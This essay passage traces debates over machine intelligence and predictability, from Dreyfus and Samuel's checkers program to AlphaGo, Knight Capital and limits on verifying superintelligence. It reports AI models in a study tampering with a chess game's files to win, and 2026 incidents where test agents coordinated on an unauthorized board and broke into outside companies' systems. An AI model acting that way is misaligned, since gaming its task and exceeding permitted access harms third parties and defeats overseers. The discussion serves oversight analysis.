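He did not deny that a machine could think. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle solve the equations that describe it. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He put his long-term hopes in machines that were not digital.

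### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at the same university as Dreyfus, answered him in a long and very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Papert accused him of the "superhuman human fallacy". He said Dreyfus had compared real machines with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything relevant. A machine that ignores the goldenrod will sometimes lose money at the races, but so will nearly every human bettor.

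Papert also accused Dreyfus of declaring a procedure impossible because he couldn't think of one. Dreyfus had argued that a program would get caught in a circle if the meaning of each word depended on all the others. Papert replied with two equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Neither unknown can be found before the other, but any schoolchild can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Dreyfus had confused two meanings of "definite". The computer handles *x* as a definite symbol even though its value isn't determined until the end.

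Papert's example shows that mutual dependence is not an obstacle in itself, but not that computers could understand language, because somebody had already written down the equations. Nobody in 1968 could write down how the meanings of all the words in a paragraph depend on one another. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, and he didn't claim that a machine could yet recognize a family resemblance between faces, another of Dreyfus's examples.

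Papert usually had the stronger argument on particular facts. Dreyfus had written that checkers is easier than chess because a program can explore every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Papert gave seven as the average number of legal moves in checkers, so looking twenty moves ahead means examining 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences. A program that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years for a single turn. Dreyfus had also predicted that a machine would not be subject to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which small marks at the ends make two equal lines look unequal. Papert replied that some existing programs made the same kind of error as people.

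Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he had emphasized one program's loss to a ten-year-old. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do might be near. If Greenblatt's program counted as a significant advance, Dreyfus's evidence for where the boundary lay was unreliable. If it didn't count because it was not a world champion, the boundary could be near and still lie beyond what most people can do.

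### Limits of the time and limits of all machines

Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to building an intelligent robot. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Others are impossible for now because nobody knows how to do them, because they cost too much, or because too few talented people are working on them. Sceptics tended to use evidence of the last three kinds to conclude that something was impossible for any finite machine.

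Dreyfus did this most clearly, drawing a conclusion about every digital computer from small programs, several of them the work of one or two people. He never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Much of his paper holds up, though, as a criticism of the methods of the time. Researchers were trying to write down rules for picking out what matters, and they made little progress in the areas he called non-formal.

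Researchers eventually succeeded by training large networks on enormous quantities of text, images or games, a process that adjusts the numbers inside the networks automatically. Present language models, which are trained this way, have no trouble with the box in the pen. They run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware. But nobody wrote the rules by which they resolve an ambiguous word, and nobody can list them.

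Papert did not foresee this either. He expected intelligence to come from giving machines much more knowledge and a good deal of programming to organize it, and he made fun of "romantic" researchers who hoped it would emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines. He was right that an intelligent system would have to be large, but the romantics were closer to right about the method.

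Taube and Lucas made arguments about all machines that follow rules. Taube's argument would rule out the translation that computers now do, so that translation is evidence against it. No performance by a machine could count against Lucas's argument, because he had already accepted that machines could win at almost everything.

### What machines can do now

Mathematics is a severe test of the sceptics' claims, because the answers are hard to find and often easy to check. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems assembled by the research organization Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on its hardest tier was about 5 percent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores are not for the same set of problems, as *FrontierMath Tier 4* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes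 a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the whole collection. But these corrections can hardly account for most of the rise.

Those were known questions with definite answers. In October 2026 OpenAI went further and published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

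Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it adopted in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure Claude's share of the decisions about what to build. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

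Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closest to testing what Dreyfus said about separating the essential from the accidental. They gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models may do better, but these results suggest that carrying out research and judging what is worth concluding from it are still different dimensions, in Armer's sense.

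Some prominent researchers still deny that present systems have general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra has it, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). LeCun objects to a method, as Dreyfus did in the sounder half of his argument, and has spent his career trying to build intelligent machines by other means. Someone who agrees with him can expect the machines Turing and Good described to arrive later than the companies say, but has no reason to think they will never arrive.

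## Can makers foresee what a learning machine does, and find out in time?

Wiener and Samuel were arguing about programs that were already running in 1960. Samuel's reassurance holds only if the makers of a learning machine can predict what it will do, or can at least find out soon enough to stop it. In 1950, Turing had denied that makers can always predict this. Samuel's own checkers program provides some of the best early evidence on whether they can. Evidence on whether makers can find out in time comes mostly from later machines that caused harm outside games.

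### Turing on being surprised

Turing treated Lovelace more kindly than the people who quoted her against him. He agreed with Hartree that her evidence gave her no reason to believe the Analytical Engine could think, but this did not show that it never could. He thought the engine may have had this ability without anyone noticing, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that thinks.

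Turing then looked for a version of the Lovelace objection that someone could check. The claim that a machine never does anything really new is hard to test, because nobody can be sure that his own original work did not grow from something a teacher once told him. The claim that a machine can never take us by surprise is easier to test, and Turing rejected it from his own experience. Machines frequently surprised him because of his own mistakes. He would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

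This testimony is weak on its own, because a critic could reply that Turing was surprised only because he was hasty, and that a more careful man would have expected the result. His better argument applies even to careful people. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that when a mind takes in a fact, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". The assumption is often useful, but it is false, and people who forget that it is false will think that merely working out consequences adds nothing.

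Consequences can be hard to work out even when they follow entirely from known facts. A child can learn the rules of checkers, and those rules determine the result of perfect play, but finding that result took an enormous computation. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) recounts how Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta completed it in 2007, with a database of almost 40 trillion endgame positions. They found that perfect play from the starting position ends in a draw.

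Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict what it would do with a number nobody had tried. Turing could have predicted the output, because he had the program and could have run it on a second machine. Engineers do much the same when they test a machine before they rely on it. Testing is a good way to foresee what a machine will do, provided that the machine doesn't change afterward and meets the same kinds of situation in use. Both conditions are harder to meet with a learning program, because it changes as it runs and its new behavior may lead it into situations that its old behavior never reached.

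Toward the end of the paper, Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, although he may still be able to predict its behavior to some extent. This partly supports Samuel, since a dog's owner is in the same position and usually manages well enough. But predicting behavior "to some extent" is a much weaker claim than Samuel's remark that nothing comes out which has not been put in.

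Samuel had allowed one exception to that remark, the occasional malfunction. Turing separated malfunctions, which he called errors of functioning, from errors of conclusion. A machine that draws general conclusions from its experience will sometimes draw false ones, even if every part of it works as designed. Checking the machine for faulty parts won't reveal an error of this kind.

### Ashby's chess player

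W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, asked in the title of a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He wanted to know whether a machine can show more design than its maker put into it. One traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can.

He argued that it is true only if the designer supplies everything. Suppose a designer writes down all the principles of chess he knows and builds a machine that follows them. The machine may be quicker than he is, but its principles are no better than his. Now suppose he instead gives it a random source of variations in play, and a mechanism that keeps the variations that lead to wins and discards the rest. The random source will produce moves he would never have considered, and the results of the games will provide information he did not have about which of them were good.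 After enough games, the machine's play reflects both what he built and what its opponents have, in effect, taught it.

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) answers the objection that a device can do no more than its designer, since it can select only what he made it select. Ashby remarked that medieval engineers could have argued in the same way that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength, since it can't give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker can keep all the wheels in a factory turning by shoveling coal into the furnace, because the burning coal supplies the energy.

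Ashby thought people could amplify selection in the same way. A gardener who wants the stones out of his soil can choose a sieve that will separate them. Ashby measured selection in bits, counting a choice between two equal possibilities as one bit. A man who decides to call one plumber rather than another makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

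The secretary example illustrates amplification well but surprise poorly, because the man knows exactly which plumber he will get. Ashby's homeostat is closer to what Wiener had in mind. Ashby built this electrical machine from four connected units, each with a needle, so that it would come to rest only when all four needles were stable in their central positions. If someone disturbed the connections, the machine tried one combination of internal settings after another until the needles settled. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. He knew the search would end when the needles settled, but he had not foreseen which combination would settle them.

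Ashby insisted that producing possibilities is easy. He took a mathematical equation thirteen symbols long and supposed that each symbol might have been any of fifty. That gives 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so the equation can be coded in 73 binary digits. If the left and right bounces of air molecules are read as binary digits, Ashby calculated, the molecules in one cubic centimeter produce this code more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce nonsense far more often, so all the difficulty is in selecting the equation.

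This makes the outcome depend heavily on the test that does the selecting, and Ashby worried about that less than he should have. He imagined using his method on society. People would ask the machine to find a stable organization with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. A country might meet these conditions by conscripting its unemployed and keeping everyone else under curfew. The designer has given up control over how the machine meets the conditions, so anything he forgot to include is at risk. Wiener's purpose gap is therefore most dangerous in machines that can outdo their designers.

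Ashby's argument shows that such machines are possible in principle, but not that this kind of search will find anything good in a reasonable time. Playing chess by trial and error alone would take an enormous amount of time, and Samuel needed a faster method.

### How the checkers program learned

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a checkers program that he had worked on for years in his spare time. It ran on an IBM 704 and usually took about thirty seconds to choose a move. It could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and estimated how good the resulting positions were. If a capture was available, it looked further, because judging a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces is misleading. It never looked more than twenty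 moves ahead.

The program then worked backward from these estimates, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose it is considering two moves, and higher scores are better for it. Move A allows the opponent two replies, which lead to positions scored +15 and −20. Move B also allows two replies, which lead to +3 and +7. The best position, +15, comes after A, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −20 instead. After B, the worst the opponent can do is +3, so the program plays B.

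Each estimate was a weighted score of the kind Wiener described, with a stored weight for each feature of the position. Samuel himself decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good and that a king was worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He didn't tell the program how much each of the other features mattered, or even whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage, and he described his list of features as redundant and incomplete.

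The simplest way the program learned was by memorizing positions with their scores. This saved time and also let the program see further ahead. Suppose the program has looked three moves ahead from some position and stored the result. If a later three-move search ends at that position, the stored score already reflects three further moves, so the program in effect looks six moves ahead. It can then store that result too, and build on it in a later game.

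The program could also change its weights. For each position, it could compare its immediate estimate with the score from the deeper search. If the two differed, it treated the deeper score as more reliable and adjusted the weights to bring the immediate estimate closer to it. In a simplified example with invented numbers and only two features, the program is ahead by 3 in freedom to move and behind by 2 in control of the center.

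| | Weight for freedom to move | Weight for control of the center | Estimate of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 4 | 4 | (4 × 3) − (4 × 2) = 4 |
| After the adjustment | 5 | 3 | (5 × 3) − (3 × 2) = 9 |

Suppose the deeper search gives a score of 10. The immediate estimate of 4 was too low, so the program raises the weight of the feature that counted in the position's favor and lowers the weight of the one that counted against it. The new estimate is 9, much closer to 10. If the deeper search had given −2 instead, the estimate would have been too high, and the program would have moved both weights the other way, to 3 and 5, for a new estimate of −1.

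The real program changed its weights more cautiously, based on how each feature had correlated with its errors over many positions. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and could replace one that helped little with another. Samuel could find out which features would end up with large weights only by letting the machine play.

The deeper search scored later positions with the same weights that the program was trying to correct, so the program was correcting some of its estimates with others. This can work because a capture several moves away shows up in the search as a piece won or lost, and Samuel had fixed the value of pieces himself. Everything the program learned therefore depended on that choice. Samuel pointed out that if someone reversed the sign of that value, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Learning could only make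 it better at that version of the game, because experience doesn't correct a learning machine's aim when the aim is wrong.

Samuel also ran into a milder problem of this kind. In checkers, two kings against one is a won game in almost any arrangement. Once the program had learned this, every move it could make led to another won position, so its scores did not favor the moves that finished the game. Several early attempts at learning failed because of this. His remedy was to reduce a score slightly for each move of delay, so that the program played for a quick win when it was ahead and prolonged the game when it was losing. Wiener had also noticed that checkers machines were clumsy at finishing a game, which he blamed on their using the same strategy at every stage.

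Samuel wanted his program to win, and had in effect told it to be in a winning position. He did not foresee that it would stall as a result, but he noticed because he could watch it play. He still had plenty of time to correct it because a wasted game of checkers harms nobody.

### How good the program was

Samuel reported that the program learned to play a better game than its author in "8 or 10 hours" of machine playing time. Wiener, in the paper that Samuel was answering, put it at 10 to 20 hours. Wiener may have been counting something else, since he wrote of playing hours of "working and indoctrination", or he may have been repeating what he had heard. Samuel's figure is more reliable because he ran the experiments. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since on either figure the machine overtook its author within a day of play.

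Wiener concluded from this that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them. But a person can lose a game to a machine and still control it. Samuel could stop the program at any time, or change by hand how far it looked ahead. He had lost only the ability to predict its next move in time, which does no harm in checkers.

Beating Samuel was also a modest achievement, since he did not claim to be an expert player. In 1962 the program won a single game against a player with a bigger reputation, Robert Nealey, a blind man from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the foremost players in the country, and many people concluded that a computer had beaten a master.

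The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's much less flattering account of the match. Nealey won the Connecticut championship in 1966, four years after the match, so he was not a former champion when he played. No recognized master had ever won that title, and Nealey had apparently earned his reputation by beating local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" checkers master.

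The moves don't support the legend either. The game was even until Nealey, on his sixteenth move, moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let the machine get a king and gained him nothing. Nine moves later the program also made a serious mistake. Nealey could then have drawn, but he didn't see how. In his notes on the game, Samuel called the program's mistake a masterstroke and declared the win certain. Nealey thought the machine had played the ending perfectly. According to Schaeffer, he was the first to point out the error in print, in a 1997 book, with the help of his own checkers program, Chinook.

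The man who wrote the program had the moves in front of him and as much time as he wanted, yet he mistook one of its worst moves for one of its best. The mistake was corrected only 35 years later, with the help of a stronger machine. Wiener had refused to promise that people would understand a machine within any fixed number of years, and this game makes his caution look reasonable. The delay hurt nobody, and the error was an ordinary human one about a difficult position. But it counts against the idea that whoever builds a machine is in the best position to judge what it has done.

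The program's later results were poor. In a rematch by mail that lasted more than five months, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, and lost all eight. The following year Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program was greatly improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters".

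He was candid about this, but exaggerated accounts spread anyway. The mathematician Richard Bellman predicted in 1965 that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years, and by the late 1970s magazines were reporting that computers were unbeatable at it. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding council why it had turned down his checkers research. The official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before. People also misjudged what learning machines would do by crediting them with abilities they did not have.

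### Move 37

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, is a much stronger case of a machine surprising its makers. On 10 March 2016, it played the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. On move 37, it placed a stone so unusually that professional commentators at first thought it might be a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. The stone proved well placed for later fighting, and AlphaGo won the game and eventually the match, four games to one.

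DeepMind's engineers could look up afterward what the program had calculated. One of its networks, which had learned from records of human games, estimated about a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a person would play the move. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search and what it had learned from playing against itself favored the move. The move came from what the engineers had put in, but none of them could have proposed it, and they probably wouldn't have approved it beforehand.

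The fourth game bears on whether people could rely on a second machine to watch the first. Lee played a brilliant 78th move, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the part of the program that estimates its chances of winning still gave it about 70 percent after the mistake. The estimate collapsed only around move 87. That part was as fast as AlphaGo but still took eight moves to detect the mistake, because it shared the blind spot that had caused it.

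A Go program that wins within the rules has done what its makers wanted, however strangely it plays. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, tested what happens when the machine's surroundings do not enforce the rules. They told language models to win against a powerful chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models that work through problems in writing before they answer, such as DeepSeek's R1, often tampered with the game instead of playing it, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the position with one in which the opponent was losing. Older models generally tried this only after the researchers had told them that ordinary play would not work.

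Most people give instructions the way the researchers did, who arguably invited tampering by telling the models to win without ruling it out. Someone who asks a friend to beat a chess program doesn't add that the friend must leave the computer's files alone. The experiment shows that a capable system can satisfy the words of a request in a way that the person making it would never have thought to forbid. It used a toy task and models that are now old, so it doesn't measure how often current systems behave like this in ordinary work.

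### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the employees of Knight Capital, an American firm that executed stock orders for brokers, had no time to study what their machine was doing. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old, unused function. When the market opened at 9:30, that server began sending out orders continuously.

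Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had been steady, shutting the system down after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

The employees could have found out earlier, because an internal system had sent a group of them 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault before the market opened. But the e-mails were not designed as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, they knew that something was badly wrong but not what it was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction too.

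Knight's staff would have done better to switch everything off, even without knowing the cause. But a trading firm is reluctant to do that in the middle of the morning, and a partial intervention requires some idea of the cause. Knight's staff had the wrong idea, and acting on it made things worse. Their software was no more intelligent than the bottle factory in Wiener's example, though much faster, so the failure did not require a machine that was clever or could learn.

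### The breaches of 2026

OpenAI's agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision) did their damage more slowly in July 2026, but people also took much longer to find out who was responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

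When OpenAI learned that its agents were involved, the attack had been over for a week, so it was too late to prevent any of the breach. The victim had announced the attack four days earlier.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Someone who read one message or file every minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to finish. Investigators can search such a record by computer, but they first have to suspect that it contains something to look for.

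METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, the attack grew out of the task that people had set, and we don't need malice or a wish for independence to explain it. The test's designers wanted to measure hacking ability within certain bounds, but the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

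OpenAI acted once it knew. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These steps may well have prevented another incident, but they came too late to help Hugging Face.

The gap was apparently even longer at Anthropic. The company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so more than three months could have passed between a breach and the announcement. Anthropic may have known before the announcement, so this is only an upper limit on the delay in finding out. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic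 said that it had halted external hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Speed explains what happened at Knight Capital better than it explains these breaches. A delay of a week or more is long by human standards, and a person who had looked at the right record on the first day could probably have stopped the agents. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, their owners had the power to act but lacked the information. The number of agents makes this lack of information harder to fix, because each agent may work slowly enough for a person to follow, but 1,200 together work too fast.

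Makers sometimes find out in time. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. The company had not foreseen this problem when it planned the release, but found it before customers had the model. Such successes attract less attention than breaches, so a list of famous failures is not enough to estimate how often makers find out too late. It shows only that they sometimes do, even at companies that employ many people to prevent it.

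### What is left of Samuel's reply

All this counts heavily against the idea that makers can foresee what a learning machine will do. Samuel's own program is enough to refute it, since he let the machine find its own weights and then misjudged one of its moves in print. He could still have said that makers will find out in time, and for checkers he would have been right. But the agents of 2026 were connected to other people's computers, and Samuel's experience with a harmless program gave him little reason to be confident about machines that could do harm.

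The recent cases also do not fit well with his claim that people must first understand more than the machine. The companies understood how to train their models and run the tests, which was enough to produce the attacks but not to anticipate them.

None of this shows that Samuel was wrong to deny machines a will of their own, and his point about responsibility mostly holds. People chose to run the tests, set some of them up wrongly, and decided how closely to watch. A company that answered a complaint from Hugging Face by blaming its agents would deserve the contempt Samuel had for talk of genies.

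The Knight Capital case suggests what this responsibility has to cover. Knight paid $12 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges. The commission faulted Knight for connecting a fast machine to the market without adequate controls to catch a mistake, and it did not need to show that anyone at the firm had intended or foreseen the trades. On this view, people who can't predict what their machine will do must make sure they will notice a mistake in time, and if they can't do that either, they should not switch it on. Samuel could have accepted this view, but it is much closer to Wiener's advice in 1960 than to the reassurance Samuel offered in reply.

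## Can anyone predict what a superior intelligence will do?

Knight Capital's staff and OpenAI's engineers failed to foresee what their machines would do, but investigators could reconstruct it afterward. Some writers have argued that nobody could say anything reliable in advance about a generally superior machine, which would leave people far worse off than in those cases. If they are right, Good's hopes and fears about such a machine are equally unreliable, since both are predictions.

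### Von Neumann's singularity and Vinge's wall

The idea's usual name, the singularity, comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote after his friend von Neumann died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

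In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. However close you get to an essential singularity, the function still takes values as near as you like to any number you choose, so you can infer almost nothing about its value from being close. Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to analytic continuation, which extends a function beyond the region where you know it. Analytic continuation cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, so if the two men chose the term carefully, they meant a point where extrapolation fails.

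But the sentence is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, because it does not mention machines and Ulam did not make clear which of them had said what. In a letter of December 1957, Ulam told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft was "written in haste" to meet a deadline. Ulam also said that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

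In 1955, *Fortune* asked well-known people to imagine America in 1980. The Free Press describes the series as generally optimistic, with von Neumann's article as the exception. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that faster technology had mainly extended the area that activities affect rather than shortened the time they take, which human reactions and habits largely fix. That area now covered the whole earth, leaving no room to absorb the tensions. He expected the crisis to get much worse by 1980 and wrote that "nobody can say" how it would end.

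In his closing paragraphs, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he claimed more generally that even small changes in technology transform political and social relationships. He wrote that these transformations are "not a priori predictable" and that most people's first guesses about them are wrong. Some of his own guesses bear this out. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a huge scale. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated copy of the essay, points out that both were still far off more than sixty years later.

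Computers play only a small part in von Neumann's essay, and he expected them to run factories and help with planning. His doubts were about how societies respond to inventions of any kind. Lukasiewicz (1974), in *The Ignorance Explosion*, applied a similar doubt to Good's ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, he wrote that the temptation to speculate about the machine's impact seemed irresistible, but he thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict it, writing "of course" without giving a reason.

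Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress by it, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence its essence. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that realistic science fiction writers had already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

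Vinge thought speed was the smaller part of the difficulty. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He thought a machine might be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, and found it hard to say what that would be like. He was still willing to predict how it would come about. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected competition between countries and companies to defeat any attempt to ban it.

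None of these writers argued in detail that prediction is impossible. Four arguments might support that claim, and each rules out a different kind of prediction.

### Predicting a better player's moves

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a machine more intelligent than any person. Someone who could predict the machine's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the premise that the machine is more intelligent than anyone.

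This reasoning works well for chess. If you always knew what the world champion would play in your position, you could play it yourself and be as good as the champion. It works less well where carrying out a decision also takes skill. Someone might foresee every shot a tennis champion will hit and still be unable to return any of them.

The proof also depends on predicting every decision. If a club player has a 90 percent chance of guessing each of a grandmaster's moves, and the guesses are independent, the chance of predicting all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 percent. The club player would predict about 36 of the 40 moves and could still lose every game because of the other four. So the proof is compatible with people predicting most of what a superior machine does. Yampolskiy accepts this. He claims only that people cannot predict such a machine's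 actions precisely and consistently, and he allows for statistical predictions that are better than chance.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such proofs, lists this one with a question about how "superhuman" is defined. The definition matters because a machine could be better than people overall without being better at every decision, and people can predict its choice when the best one is obvious.

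People can also use a second computer to predict what the first will do, which Turing had pointed out is possible in principle. If engineers run a copy of a machine on the same inputs and the copy finishes first, they will know what the original is about to do without being as intelligent as it is, because the copy does the computation. This method has the same practical limits as any other test, and if the machine is dangerous, the engineers also need to run the copy somewhere it can do no harm.

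A machine can be unpredictable without being superior to people, so surprising its makers is poor evidence that it is more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, an online encyclopedia, about a machine that is less competent than people overall but might still surprise them with its strategies, because it searches among options they have trouble handling.

### Programs that no general procedure can check

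The argument from computability, unlike the argument about better players, applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever, which is known as the halting problem.

If someone had such a procedure, a programmer could write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When it is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is therefore wrong about at least one program, so no such procedure can always be right.

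Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, used this result to argue that nobody can reliably check whether a machine will harm people. Their proof goes like this:

1. Take any program and input for which you want to know whether the program stops.
2. Write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and then, if it stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
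3. The second program harms people if and only if the first one stops.
4. So a procedure that could always tell whether a program will harm people could also solve the halting problem.
5. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

Harm is only one example of a property that no general procedure can decide. According to Rice's theorem of 1953, the same is true of any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same construction, with any chosen task in place of the harmful instruction. The theorem covers only what a program does, not how it is written, so it is still possible to decide, for example, whether a program's text contains more than a thousand characters.

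The usual proofs also rely on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, which some logicians reject. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) avoids this principle and uses a computer to check the reasoning. It starts from the known result that no general test can tell whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. Rice's theorem therefore holds even for logicians who reject the law of excluded middle.

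What follows from this result is open to question, because even if no procedure works for every program, people may still be able to work out what a particular one will do. An example that Alfonseca and colleagues gave has since turned out to illustrate this. A busy beaver is a tiny program that does as much as possible before it stops, within a fixed limit on its size. Measured by the number of symbols written, the record for programs with five internal states belonged to one that ran for 47,176,870 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 rivals were probably running forever, but that nobody had proved it. They argued that if people could not settle the behavior of such small programs, checking a superintelligent machine would be even harder.

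No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program stops, but in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined this for each of 181,385,789 five-state programs, with a proof that a computer verified. None of the programs that stop runs for more than 47,176,870 steps.

This does not show that people could do the same for a large machine, because the difficulty increases extremely fast with size. The new value was the first in over 40 years, and by 2010 the record for six states already exceeded 10 to the power of 36,534 steps. But overcoming that difficulty is a matter of effort and ingenuity, and Rice's theorem does not establish how much either can achieve.

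Alfonseca and colleagues also ask more of a safety check than people need. They require a containment method to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious inspector could refuse to run any program without a proof that it is harmless. This would reject many harmless programs, but the halting problem does not rule it out. Engineers already verify programs for uses such as train scheduling by restricting what the programs can do. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a machine useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but this is a claim about usefulness rather than a theorem.

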